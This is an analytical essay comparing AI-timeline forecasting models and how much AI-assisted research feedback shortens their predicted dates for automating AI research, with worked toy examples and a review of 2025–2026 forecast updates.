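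Six years could be too high an estimate of the time automation saves, because the FTM assumes that organizations put AI to work as soon as it is ready and that people whose tasks it takes over move to other tasks at once. Delays in either would postpone AI's contribution to research. Partly for this reason, the transition in Davidson's own forecast is about 30% longer than in the Monte Carlo results. If the transition took six and a half years instead of five and the unaided crossing still took 12, automation would save five and a half years instead of seven.

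Some omissions have the opposite effect. In the FTM, AI raises spending on chips only in line with the growth of the whole economy. If people badly wanted more computing power, they would probably use AI to build and run chip factories first. The model also leaves out AI's contribution to research outside software and hardware, although Davidson expects that to matter less at first.

The two years from faster spending growth mostly reflect a changed assumption. Davidson lets the cost of the largest training run keep doubling every three years until it reaches about 1% of world output, well above Cotra's cap. Cotra could have entered a higher cap without changing anything else in her model. Only the timing is structural, because spending in the FTM accelerates when AI reaches a certain level of ability rather than in a particular year.

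The five years from longer computation are also an assumption, in this case about the requirement. On Davidson's best guesses, developers who could train AGI would have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it, far more than research could use. They could instead use the surplus to run a weaker system for longer. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. In a threshold model with no feedback and growth of 0.36 OOMs a year, the same reduction would save three to eight years.

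The features that slow research in the FTM also belong in the run without feedback, because chip factories take time to build whether or not AI helps design the chips. Counting the two-year delay from these features as part of the structure's effect would reduce that effect to four years, but it would confuse a more cautious forecast of human research with the consequences of automating that research.

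The ten-year difference between the medians therefore overstates the effect of feedback. With a requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of 4 OOMs and the growth rates Davidson used in 2023, that effect is probably six or seven years.

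## How faster input growth changes the size of the effect

The saving of six or seven years depends on the growth rates Davidson used in 2023, and effective compute has since grown much faster. When v, the pace without AI's help, is larger, developers cross each OOM faster even without that help, so the same speedup m saves less time.

### Two growth rates and two structures

Suppose the requirement is 8 OOMs away and feedback halves the time it takes to cross the last 4, as in the earlier toy model of research automation.

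| Growth without AI's help | Threshold run | Feedback run | Years saved by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years | 12 years | 4 |
| 1 OOM a year | 8 years | 6 years | 2 |

Feedback shortens the wait by a quarter in both rows, which saves 4 years when the wait is 16 years but only 2 when it is 8. Doubling the growth rate also saves less time when feedback has already shortened the wait. It saves 8 years in the threshold model and 6 in the feedback model.

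Suppose one forecaster publishes the slow threshold run and another publishes the fast feedback run, with dates ten years apart. If we switch feedback on first, the wait falls from 16 years to 12, and faster growth then reduces it to 6. If we raise growth first, the wait falls from 16 years to 8, and feedback then reduces it to 6. Both calculations are correct, but structure accounts for 4 of the ten years (40%) in the first and 2 (20%) in the second.

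The answers differ because the two changes overlap. The change in structure alone would save 4 years and the change in growth alone would save 8, but together they save 10 rather than 12. Either change alone would save two of those years, and nothing in the models determines which one should get the credit. Averaging over both orders splits the overlap equally, giving 3 years to structure and 7 to growth. This is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. It is a reasonable convention, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should say that they have used it.

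Whether ratios avoid the problem depends on the year from which one starts counting. With the original starting year, feedback multiplies the wait by 0.75 and faster growth multiplies it by 0.5, in either order. If we count from four years earlier, feedback shortens the wait under slow growth from 20 years to 16, a saving of a fifth, and the wait under fast growth from 12 years to 10, a saving of a sixth.

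### When people are already adding research quickly

The example assumes that AI doubles the pace at both growth rates, which may overstate the effect of feedback when growth is fast. With diminishing returns, the time saved shrinks as the rate at which research input was already growing, g, rises. Doubling research input saved 1.4 years when g was 25% a year and software accounted for half the growth in effective compute.

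In a 2025 update of the FTM, software research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, a continuously compounded rate g of about 88%. Software supplies about 44% of the growth in effective compute. With these values, doubling research input saves about 0.35 years, a quarter of the earlier figure, because people would have doubled it anyway in less than ten months.

Faster growth also gives developers more computing power to run AI researchers, so m may rise sooner. That would offset part of the loss.

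### The Full Takeoff Model with 2025 inputs

The 2025 update keeps Davidson's structure but changes two of his assumptions, one of which is how fast effective compute grows. According to Epoch AI's trend data, the physical compute used in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year. Effective compute was therefore growing about 12-fold a year, or 1.1 OOMs, compared with 2.5-fold, or 0.4 OOMs, in the original model.

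The FTM calculates this growth instead of taking it as an input, so the update raised the rates that produce it: the growth of hardware research, software research and the share of the world's compute that goes into training. It kept the return to software research at Davidson's 1.25, which turns a 2.4-fold yearly increase in research inputs into a threefold improvement in software.

The author also changed the requirement, estimating it from what AI could already do. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% automation to full automation takes about 6 orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, and going from 2.5% takes a little over 5. That puts the requirement at about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

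The 2.5% figure is a judgement. METR had found that leading models could match researchers given a few hours on an engineering problem, but such tests don't measure what share of a researcher's job AI could take over. On the same curve, a share of 1% would put the requirement near 10³³, and 10% would put it near 3 × 10³¹. Those requirements are 1.5 OOMs apart, a gap that takes less than a year and a half to cross at the new growth rate and almost four years at the old one. Faster growth therefore also reduces how far an error in the requirement shifts the timeline.

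| Growth in effective compute | Requirement 10³⁶ | Requirement 2 × 10³² |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

If we round late 2034 to 2035 and late 2028 to 2029, the two changes together save 11 years. If growth changes first, it saves 5 years and the change in the requirement saves 6. If growth changes last, it saves 3 and the requirement saves 8. Averaged over both orders, growth saves 4 years and the requirement saves 7. The author credits faster growth with about half of the total change, which is roughly right if growth changes first but too high if it changes last.

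All four dates come from runs with feedback on, so the 11 years don't include any effect of changing the structure. Measuring that effect would require repeating the four runs with feedback off. One could then average each factor's effect over the six possible orders of changing structure, growth and requirement.

The update also contains three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026 (aggressive), 2027 or 2028 (central) and the mid-2030s (conservative). The author calculated them in spreadsheets rather than with the FTM's simulation, entering the growth of compute and algorithms year by year. This left out the loops through which AI raises output, investment and research, though he added a speedup by hand for roughly the last year before full automation. The scenarios are therefore closer to threshold projections with a sudden speedup at the end. Their growth rates also differ from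 those in the late-2028 run, so comparing the dates would not show what the loops contribute.

### Threshold models on later data

In October 2023, Epoch AI raised the Direct Approach's range for yearly growth in training spending from 34–91% (0.13–0.28 OOMs) to 146–246% (0.39–0.54 OOMs). The revised model gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, but Epoch AI made other changes too, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of faster spending growth.

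Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* tests the effect of growth more cleanly. The tournament experts' figure for current spending matched Epoch's $60 million, so her run with their inputs changed only the growth inputs. This lowered the probability of TAI by 2050 from 70% to 49% and moved the median 16 years later, more than the gap between Davidson's median and Cotra's.

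Reruns of Bio Anchors mix several changes or use forecasts instead of observations. With the superforecasters' median inputs, Hadshar puts the model's median at about 2090. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, partly because developers were getting more computation for their money. Chips had become two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large buyers paid a third to a half of the prices she had assumed, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these raise FLOP per dollar by 6 to 13 times, but they change the starting point more than the growth rate. Another adaptation from 2022 gives a median of 2036, but it combines faster algorithmic progress with a smaller model and different weights on the anchors.

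In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses figures from the 2025 update to put actual growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, from 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She based her estimate on an old image-recognition task, for which researchers had probably already found the easiest improvements. Later work found that measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one.

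Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to current forecasts. He gives no rerun date, but a rough calculation can test the claim. At 0.36 OOMs a year, Cotra's effective compute grows by 9 OOMs between 2025 and 2050. Suppose the observed rates continue after 2025:

| Correction to Cotra's growth rates | OOMs a year | Developers cover the 9 OOMs by about |
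|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 2050 |
| Algorithms only | 0.72 | 2037 |
| Physical compute only | 0.68 | 2038 |
| Both | 1.03 | 2034 |

These dates are probably too early, because the calculation ignores Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress and starts from her assumed $1 billion training run in 2025. They support Alexander's view that algorithmic progress mattered a great deal. But correcting physical compute alone would have helped almost as much, and the corrections again overlap heavily, so it is misleading to blame the error on one parameter.

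Alexander also writes that the FTM gives 2030 when run with Epoch's numbers. That date depends on both the lower requirement and faster input growth. With the faster growth alone, the FTM gives late 2034.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* attributes much of the recent speedup to test-time compute, meaning longer computation on each problem. It estimates that GPT-5's training run was less than one order of magnitude larger than GPT-4's, whereas earlier generations were about two orders of magnitude apart. A commenter answers that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it gave a one-time saving of perhaps two years and cannot replace larger training runs for long.

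The dispute affects the size of the structural effect. If test-time compute makes effective compute grow faster year after year, feedback can save less time. If test-time compute was a one-time gain that lowered the training requirement, the milestone comes sooner, but each OOM that AI later helps to cross takes as long as before. The commenter's argument favors the second reading.

The base year in Bio Anchors is also unclear. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a point from David Schneider-Joseph about Cotra's adjustment for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones. She relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so it is unclear why the resulting requirement should refer to 2020 algorithms in particular. At Cotra's rate of progress, the five years from 2020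 to 2025 amount to about 0.6 OOMs, so the choice of base year hardly matters. At threefold a year, they amount to 2.4 OOMs. A rerun that uses the faster rate without settling the base year could be wrong by two years or more.

### Comparing the structures on recent inputs

None of these reruns compares the same model with and without feedback on recent inputs. Comparing different models again mixes the effect of feedback with other differences between them. For example, the revised Direct Approach gives an earlier date without feedback than *GATE* does with it, but GATE's requirement is far higher.

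The nearest substitute is in the 2025 update, whose author estimates that AI's help brings full automation forward by one to two years in the central scenario. Without that help, he expects a training run of about 5 × 10³¹ effective FLOP in 2029, which he considers roughly enough. But that run is only a quarter of his stated requirement, and closing the gap would take most of another year at the scenario's growth rate, which favors two years over one.

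The earlier comparison of crossing times leads to a similar result. The update keeps Davidson's effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs, which now takes about 4 years to cross without AI's help instead of 12. If AI still saved 60% of that time, it would save a little over two years instead of seven. The saving could be smaller, because extra research saves less time when human research is growing quickly, and because recent growth may already include some help from AI.

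This comparison can easily go wrong, as a threshold calculation on the update's inputs shows. If developers start from 10²⁷ effective FLOP at the end of 2024 and increase it 12-fold a year, they reach 2 × 10³² around the end of 2029. The FTM gives late 2028, so feedback appears to bring the date forward by a year. With the higher requirement of 10³⁶, the threshold calculation gives early 2033 and the FTM gives late 2034, so feedback appears to cause a delay. This is probably because the FTM limits the share of the world's compute that one training run can use, while the threshold calculation lets growth continue at the same rate forever. A fair comparison would apply that limit to both.

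Small changes in how a model represents feedback can matter more than this one- or two-year reduction. The AI Futures Project reports that changes to its model between April and December 2025 moved its median forecast for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. Most of the shift came from modeling research automation differently rather than from new evidence about AI.

### If growth slows around 2030

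One objection to using recent growth rates is that they cannot last. The 2025 update projects that sustaining them beyond about 2030 would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for training, and about as much again on running the resulting systems for customers. It estimates that energy could limit training runs at about 10²⁹ physical FLOP, data and chip production near 10³⁰, and communication delays within data centers near 10³¹.

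Whether these limits affect the arrival date depends on how much effective compute is required. By late 2029, seven years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would add 3.3 OOMs, so a run of 2 × 10³² effective FLOP would need about 10²⁹ physical FLOP. Developers would reach the energy limit just as they met the requirement. A requirement of 10³⁶ effective FLOP would need several times 10³⁰ physical FLOP even in 2033, well past that limit.

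A slowdown would generally increase the structural effect. In the example with 8 OOMs to cover, suppose growth starts at 1 OOM a year and later falls to 0.5, and feedback again doubles the pace over the last 4 OOMs.

| Growth halves after | Threshold run | Feedback run | Years saved by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 years | 6 years | 2 |
| 7 years | 9 years | 6 years | 3 |
| 6 years | 10 years | 6 years | 4 |
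| 4 years | 12 years | 8 years | 4 |

A slowdown to half speed after 6 years doubles the saving. The feedback run has just reached the requirement by then, so the slowdown doesn't affect it, but the threshold run still has 2 OOMs to go. Something similar could happen around 2030 if feedback moves the milestone from just after the slowdown to just before it.

The Direct Approach shows how slow growth could become once spending and algorithms approach their limits. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis used the model's interactive version to require that AI's text stay convincing for ten times as long, and the median moved from 2033 to 2057. With the central scaling law and Epoch's downward adjustment, this change raises the requirement by about 4.6 OOMs, which implies that effective compute grows by only about 0.2 OOMs a year between those dates. AI that doubled this rate would save two and a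 half years on every OOM.

The 2025 update's conservative scenario is similar. Compute and algorithmic efficiency each eventually grow by only 50% a year, which adds 0.35 OOMs a year to effective compute, and the requirement rises to 10³⁵. On those figures, developers would still be three or four OOMs short in 2035. In the scenario, AI closes that gap within about a year of starting to speed up algorithmic research. Without AI's help it would take about a decade, so feedback saves roughly eight to ten years. The exact figure depends on the jump that the author added by hand.

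The same shortages could also weaken feedback. If AI researchers have ideas but no chips to test them on, or if investors stop raising budgets however useful AI becomes, m will fall along with v. In the example, once growth drops to 0.5 OOMs a year, the last 4 OOMs take 8 years without AI's help. Feedback would then save less than the two years it saved when growth was fast only if AI sped up progress by less than a third.

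## Feedback models that set the requirement from measured AI performance

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, derives its requirement from a trend in AI's measured performance rather than from brains or scaling laws, and combines that requirement with research feedback. In April 2025 the group published a model alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. It replaced that model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

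### The time horizon

METR gives AI systems software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time skilled people need to complete them. It then fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four months.

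The simplest forecast chooses a time horizon long enough for the milestone and extends the trend in measured horizons until it reaches that length. Because it extends the trend by date alone, it doesn't account for slower growth in compute or for AI speeding up research.

### From a horizon to a requirement

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines an AC as an AI that could replace all the company's programmers, using 5% of the company's compute, and keep the company progressing as fast as it would with those programmers and no AI.

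To find the requirement, the model first calculates how effective compute would grow if people did all the research. It uses this human-only path to convert release dates into amounts of effective compute, which turns the trend in the horizon over time into a trend over effective compute. It then extends that trend to the horizon an AC would need, and the effective compute at that point is the requirement. Finally, it recalculates the growth in effective compute with AI doing part of the research. The AC arrives when this faster path reaches the requirement.

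Suppose that the horizon is now one hour and doubles every five months, and that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year on the human-only path. Each doubling then takes 0.42 OOMs. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, estimates that an AC needs a horizon of about 130 years of human work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 260,000 hours, which is 18 doublings from one hour. The requirement is therefore 7.5 OOMs above today's effective compute.

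Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, commented under the post that even three years would be far more than enough to automate most coding. In this example, a three-year horizon puts the requirement 5.2 OOMs away. Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo also assumes a shorter horizon than Lifland does. Nobody has measured tasks anywhere near this long, and Kwa doubts that a horizon of several years has a clear meaning. A person on a three-year project gets feedback from a manager, and the definition of the horizon doesn't say how much feedback the AI would get.

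The requirement also determines how quickly AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute. The model fits this curve to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and to reach full automation at the AC's requirement.

In the model, automating a large share of coding speeds up research only modestly. If AI did half of all coding tasks, with no limit on how much work it could do on them, the effect would equal having at most 2.8 times as many programmers, because coding tasks are modeled as poor substitutes for one another (ρ is −2). The model then takes roughly the square root, since doubling the number of programmers does not double the speed of a project, which leaves a factor of 1.7. Finally, it combines programming with computing power for experiments. If the two had equal weight, research would go only about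 1.3 times as fast. With Lifland's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by a factor of 1.1 at the end of 2025.

The AI Futures Model therefore still has a threshold. One of its developers points out that Bio Anchors could supply the requirement in place of the time horizon. A reply to Kwa under the post reports two runs that test how much else the horizon affects. Weakening the trend's upward curve and lengthening its doubling time each delayed the AC to about the start of 2040, and superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both runs. The two settings seem to matter mainly because they change when AI reaches the requirement.

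### Five years between two models with feedback

With Lifland's median settings, the AI 2027 model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. A superhuman coder is similar to the AC but must be faster and more efficient. The authors break down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years |
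| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Slower growth of compute and research staff | about 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting an error. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, the speedup gives software only a head start. In the earlier example of doubled research input, a target reached after four years would have taken six years without the doubling. Under the old model's assumption, it would have taken eight.

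The rest comes from how the old model estimated AI's speedup between the present and the milestone. At the halfway point, measured in orders of magnitude, the speedup was halfway to its final value on a logarithmic scale. If AI eventually made research nine times faster, it would already make research three times faster at the halfway point. The new model gives much smaller speedups in between. About half of that difference comes from a bug, and the other half comes from the choice of method.

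The experiment-compute change also weakens feedback, so changes in how strongly AI speeds up its own development account for two or three of the five years, even though both models include research feedback. That shift is large compared with the six or seven years that automation saves in the FTM, so we can infer little about the date a model predicts from the fact that it includes feedback.

The 80% horizon had also grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings implied, which accounts for 0.6 years of the delay.

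### When the trend itself curves upward

The authors expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, even when plotted against effective compute. Kokotajlo argues that AI will eventually do better than people at tasks of any length, at which point its horizon will be infinite. A trend that doubles at regular intervals never reaches infinity, so each doubling should take less effective compute than the one before.

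This curvature can make the AC arrive earlier even if AI does no research. In the example above, suppose each doubling takes 10% less effective compute than the last. The 18 doublings then take 3.5 OOMs instead of 7.5, and the horizon becomes infinite at 4.2 OOMs. The table adds research feedback, assuming, as in the earlier toy model, that AI's help halves the time needed.

| Horizon trend | Distance to the requirement | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
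|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.5 OOMs | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Curved | 3.5 OOMs | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |

Curvature lowers the requirement, while feedback speeds up progress towards it. Either one alone shortens the timeline by about four years here, so a forecast that includes both can easily attribute curvature's effect to feedback. Curvature also halves the time feedback saves, because it leaves fewer OOMs for AI to help with. The disagreement over the AC's horizon matters less with curvature too, because raising it from three years to 130 adds only 0.5 OOMs on the curved trend, compared with 2.3 on the exponential one.

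In the actual model, Kokotajlo finds that a plain exponential moves the AC date from 2029 to 2034 with his other settings unchanged. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030. Kwa reports in his note for METR that changing the curvature parameter can put the AC anywhere from 2028 to 2049. In the older AI 2027 model, switching to an exponential trend delayed the superhuman coder by only 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028, probably because that model's stronger feedback made the extra orders of magnitude quicker to cross.

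One commenter objected that the argument for curvature is about how the horizon rises with effective compute, which need not affect how much effective compute AI needs to replace programmers. An author replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an AC. This reply is reasonable if the required horizon has a fixed meaning, but Kokotajlo says that switching to an exponential would change how he interprets horizons and perhaps which horizon an AC needs. Changing only the curvature therefore probably exaggerates the uncertainty, though the 21-year range is wide enough that substantial uncertainty could remain.

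The horizon may also be a poor measure of how well AI can do real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade. He cites OpenAI data on internal research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would suggest. If he is right, the horizon required for an AC is longer on METR's tasks than it would be if those tasks were like real work.

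### A run without AI's help

None of these comparisons gives the structural effect, because AI assists research in every run. The December post reports no date with that assistance switched off, although it mentions that the model's website lets users disable certain features. The model already calculates a human-only path to find the requirement, so the missing date is the year when that path reaches the requirement.

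Kwa's simpler model makes the experiment easier to describe. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. It consists of two equations:

S' = (L ÷ (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × ln(C × S ÷ E)))

The first is the research equation from earlier, with the same S and β and with research input written in terms of labour and compute. L is the number of human researchers, all of whom work on the tasks AI cannot do, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ measure how strongly research responds to labour and compute, respectively.

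The second equation makes the automated share depend on effective compute, C × S. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and k, which Kwa writes as v, sets how quickly automation rises with further gains. In his range for k, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 0.7 to 1.8 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes 3 to 8.4.

Kwa chose three assumptions to delay the result. The first is that capabilities do not curve upward as the horizon does in the AI Futures Model. The second is that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. The third is that extra AI work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of work on tasks that humans still do, so labour gets only the smallest boost described earlier, 1/(1−f). Kwa also combined research labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which brings the result forward because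 either one can raise output without limit.

Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, when AI could do 25% to 50% of the work. In his model, research staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, though he gives it as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

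One could isolate the effect of further automation by holding f at its January 2026 value in the first equation while letting it rise in the second. Software would then improve only through growth in human labour and compute, and the second equation would still show when AI became capable of 99% of the work. Holding f constant in both equations would prevent the model from ever reaching that milestone.

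A rough calculation with every parameter at the middle of Kwa's range puts 99% automation in early 2033 if f rises in both equations, and in late 2033 if f stays constant in the first equation. Further automation therefore brings the date forward by only about nine months, or by about 15 months if research responds to labour as strongly as his ranges allow. In the middle case, removing the help that AI was already giving in January 2026 would delay the date by about another month.

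The saving is small because Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. With the middle values, multiplying labour by 100 makes research input only about 2.6 times larger. Much of the remaining growth in research input comes from compute, which follows a preset path whether or not AI helps. This is consistent with Kwa's own tests, in which the weight on labour has only a modest effect on his dates, while diminishing returns and the speed of automation matter most.

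Nine months is probably too low an estimate for AI research in general. Kwa's model does not separately represent research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, so it can't account for AI with better taste getting more from the same chips. The AI Futures Model includes this effect, though it matters mostly after the AC arrives.

### Replacing the horizon

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two other ways to set the AC's requirement, which the AI Futures Project added in August 2026. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues extend that relationship to the revenue they think would match an AC. The other method, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds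 up programmers at AI companies.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives around May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of a range that METR measured, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.04 would move the AC to about April 2030, and a value of 4 would move it to about September 2027. This range is much narrower than the one Kwa found for curvature, although the doubling time is uncertain too.

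This simplified version has no feedback, because uplift grows at a preset rate until it crosses a threshold. The authors still say it gives similar results to the full model. AI's contribution has little time to change the date in less than two years. Recent growth in uplift may also already reflect some help from AI, in which case extrapolating it includes part of the feedback without modeling it explicitly.

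The authors find it encouraging that all three methods give similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. The same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simplified uplift results before he set his uplift parameters.

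The August update also corrects how the model handles AI's existing contribution to progress. Earlier versions assumed that current progress was as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone. Suppose effective compute is growing by 1.2 OOMs a year, and 0.2 of that comes from AI. If the horizon doubles every five months, each doubling takes 0.5 OOMs, not 0.42, and the requirement in the earlier example is 9 OOMs away instead of 7.5. The old method would have set the requirement too low and then let AI speed up progress toward it, counting part of AI's contribution twice. The AI Futures Project says this made its predictions too early.

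Using uplift to set the requirement makes the effect of the feedback structure harder to measure. The model now calculates the requirement from how quickly AI's help with coding is growing, so changing that growth changes both the requirement and the feedback. A fair test would reuse the requirement from a normal run in a run where AI gives no help.

### The forecasts during 2026

The group's published forecasts include the authors' adjustments to the model's output. Until August, the authors had not settled whether to forecast what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They now forecast how soon AI could arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible. A government limit on training runs could therefore delay the AC without making the forecast wrong.

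| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo's median is 2030 and Lifland's is mid-2032 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount | Unclear |
| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier than in April. Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 | As fast as technically feasible |
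| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). As a separate check, the group compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. At 75%, the AC would arrive in mid-2027.

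A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace all of a company's human researchers, not just its programmers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the forecast to 2027 after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

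The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The estimate still helped move the forecast for replacing all researchers to an earlier year than Kokotajlo's April median for replacing only programmers.

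## Telling feedback apart from a faster trend

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, complicates the use of recent growth rates in timeline models. Once AI helps researchers, the measured growth rate includes the effect of that help. A forecaster who uses this rate in a threshold model treats the feedback as exogenous, while one who uses it in a feedback model, as if people had achieved it alone, counts AI's present help twice.

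### One measured rate, four dates

Suppose the requirement is 4 OOMs away and people alone would raise effective compute by 0.8 OOMs a year, but AI already does a fifth of the research (f = 0.2). In the earlier toy model, AI multiplies the pace by 1/(1−f), so a forecaster who measures growth today finds 1 OOM a year. If f rises evenly from 0.2 to 1 over the remaining distance, the time needed for each OOM falls steadily from a year to zero. It averages half a year, so the milestone arrives in two years.

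| Model | Pace entered as the pace without AI's help | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.8 OOMs a year (correct) | 5 |
| Threshold | 1 OOM a year (measured) | 4 |
| Feedback | 0.8 OOMs a year (correct) | 2 |
| Feedback | 1 OOM a year (measured) | 1.6 |

The structural effect in this example is three years, because feedback shortens the forecast from 5 years to 2. If the forecaster enters the measured pace only in the threshold run, the effect shrinks to two years, because that run already includes AI's present help and leaves out only the growth of that help. Entering the measured pace in both runs gives them a shared input, but the resulting effect of 2.4 years is still too small, and the feedback date is about five months too early.

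Diminishing returns are another source of error, because growth would gradually fall back if AI's help stopped increasing today. A threshold model that carries the measured pace forward for decades would therefore overestimate progress even in that case.

To correct the measured rate, a forecaster has to estimate AI's current speedup and divide it out. Kwa's simplified model for METR handles this by setting software growth and the automated share for the same month, January 2026, so its fivefold yearly growth already includes AI's help. With the middle of his ranges, software would have been growing about 4.3-fold a year without that help, so AI supplied about a tenth of the growth.

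A contribution that small is hard to find in the data, because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, describes the usual method. Researchers measure how much AI capabilities have risen, subtract what the growth in training compute would have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The rest also includes the effects of anything else that improves AI, such as better data or AI researchers. Two estimates of this progress, covering the whole process of building a model, are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. They differ by almost 0.5 OOMs a year, about seven times the contribution that Kwa's middle values give to AI.

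Part of the remainder may also depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that progress, and a feedback model fitted to the whole remainder would overstate what they could do. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a fixed stock of chips might limit progress less than this. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large models because their compute was growing, and might have found others if it had not been.

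### The acceleration since 2024

Two public measures show AI improving faster since about 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time of its 50% time horizon at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its estimates, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and newer estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

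AI's help with research could cause such a speedup, but it probably came too late to explain why progress became almost twice as fast from April 2024. Kwa describes the automation of AI research as minimal before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not conclusively above zero even in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code.

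Kokotajlo offered another explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. In 2024, AI companies began rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. While RL takes up little of a company's training compute, the company can expand it much faster than its total compute. For example, raising RL's share from 1% to 50% gives a fifty-fold increase on top of any growth in the total. After that, RL can grow little faster than the total. Kokotajlo therefore expected progress to slow toward its long-run rate.

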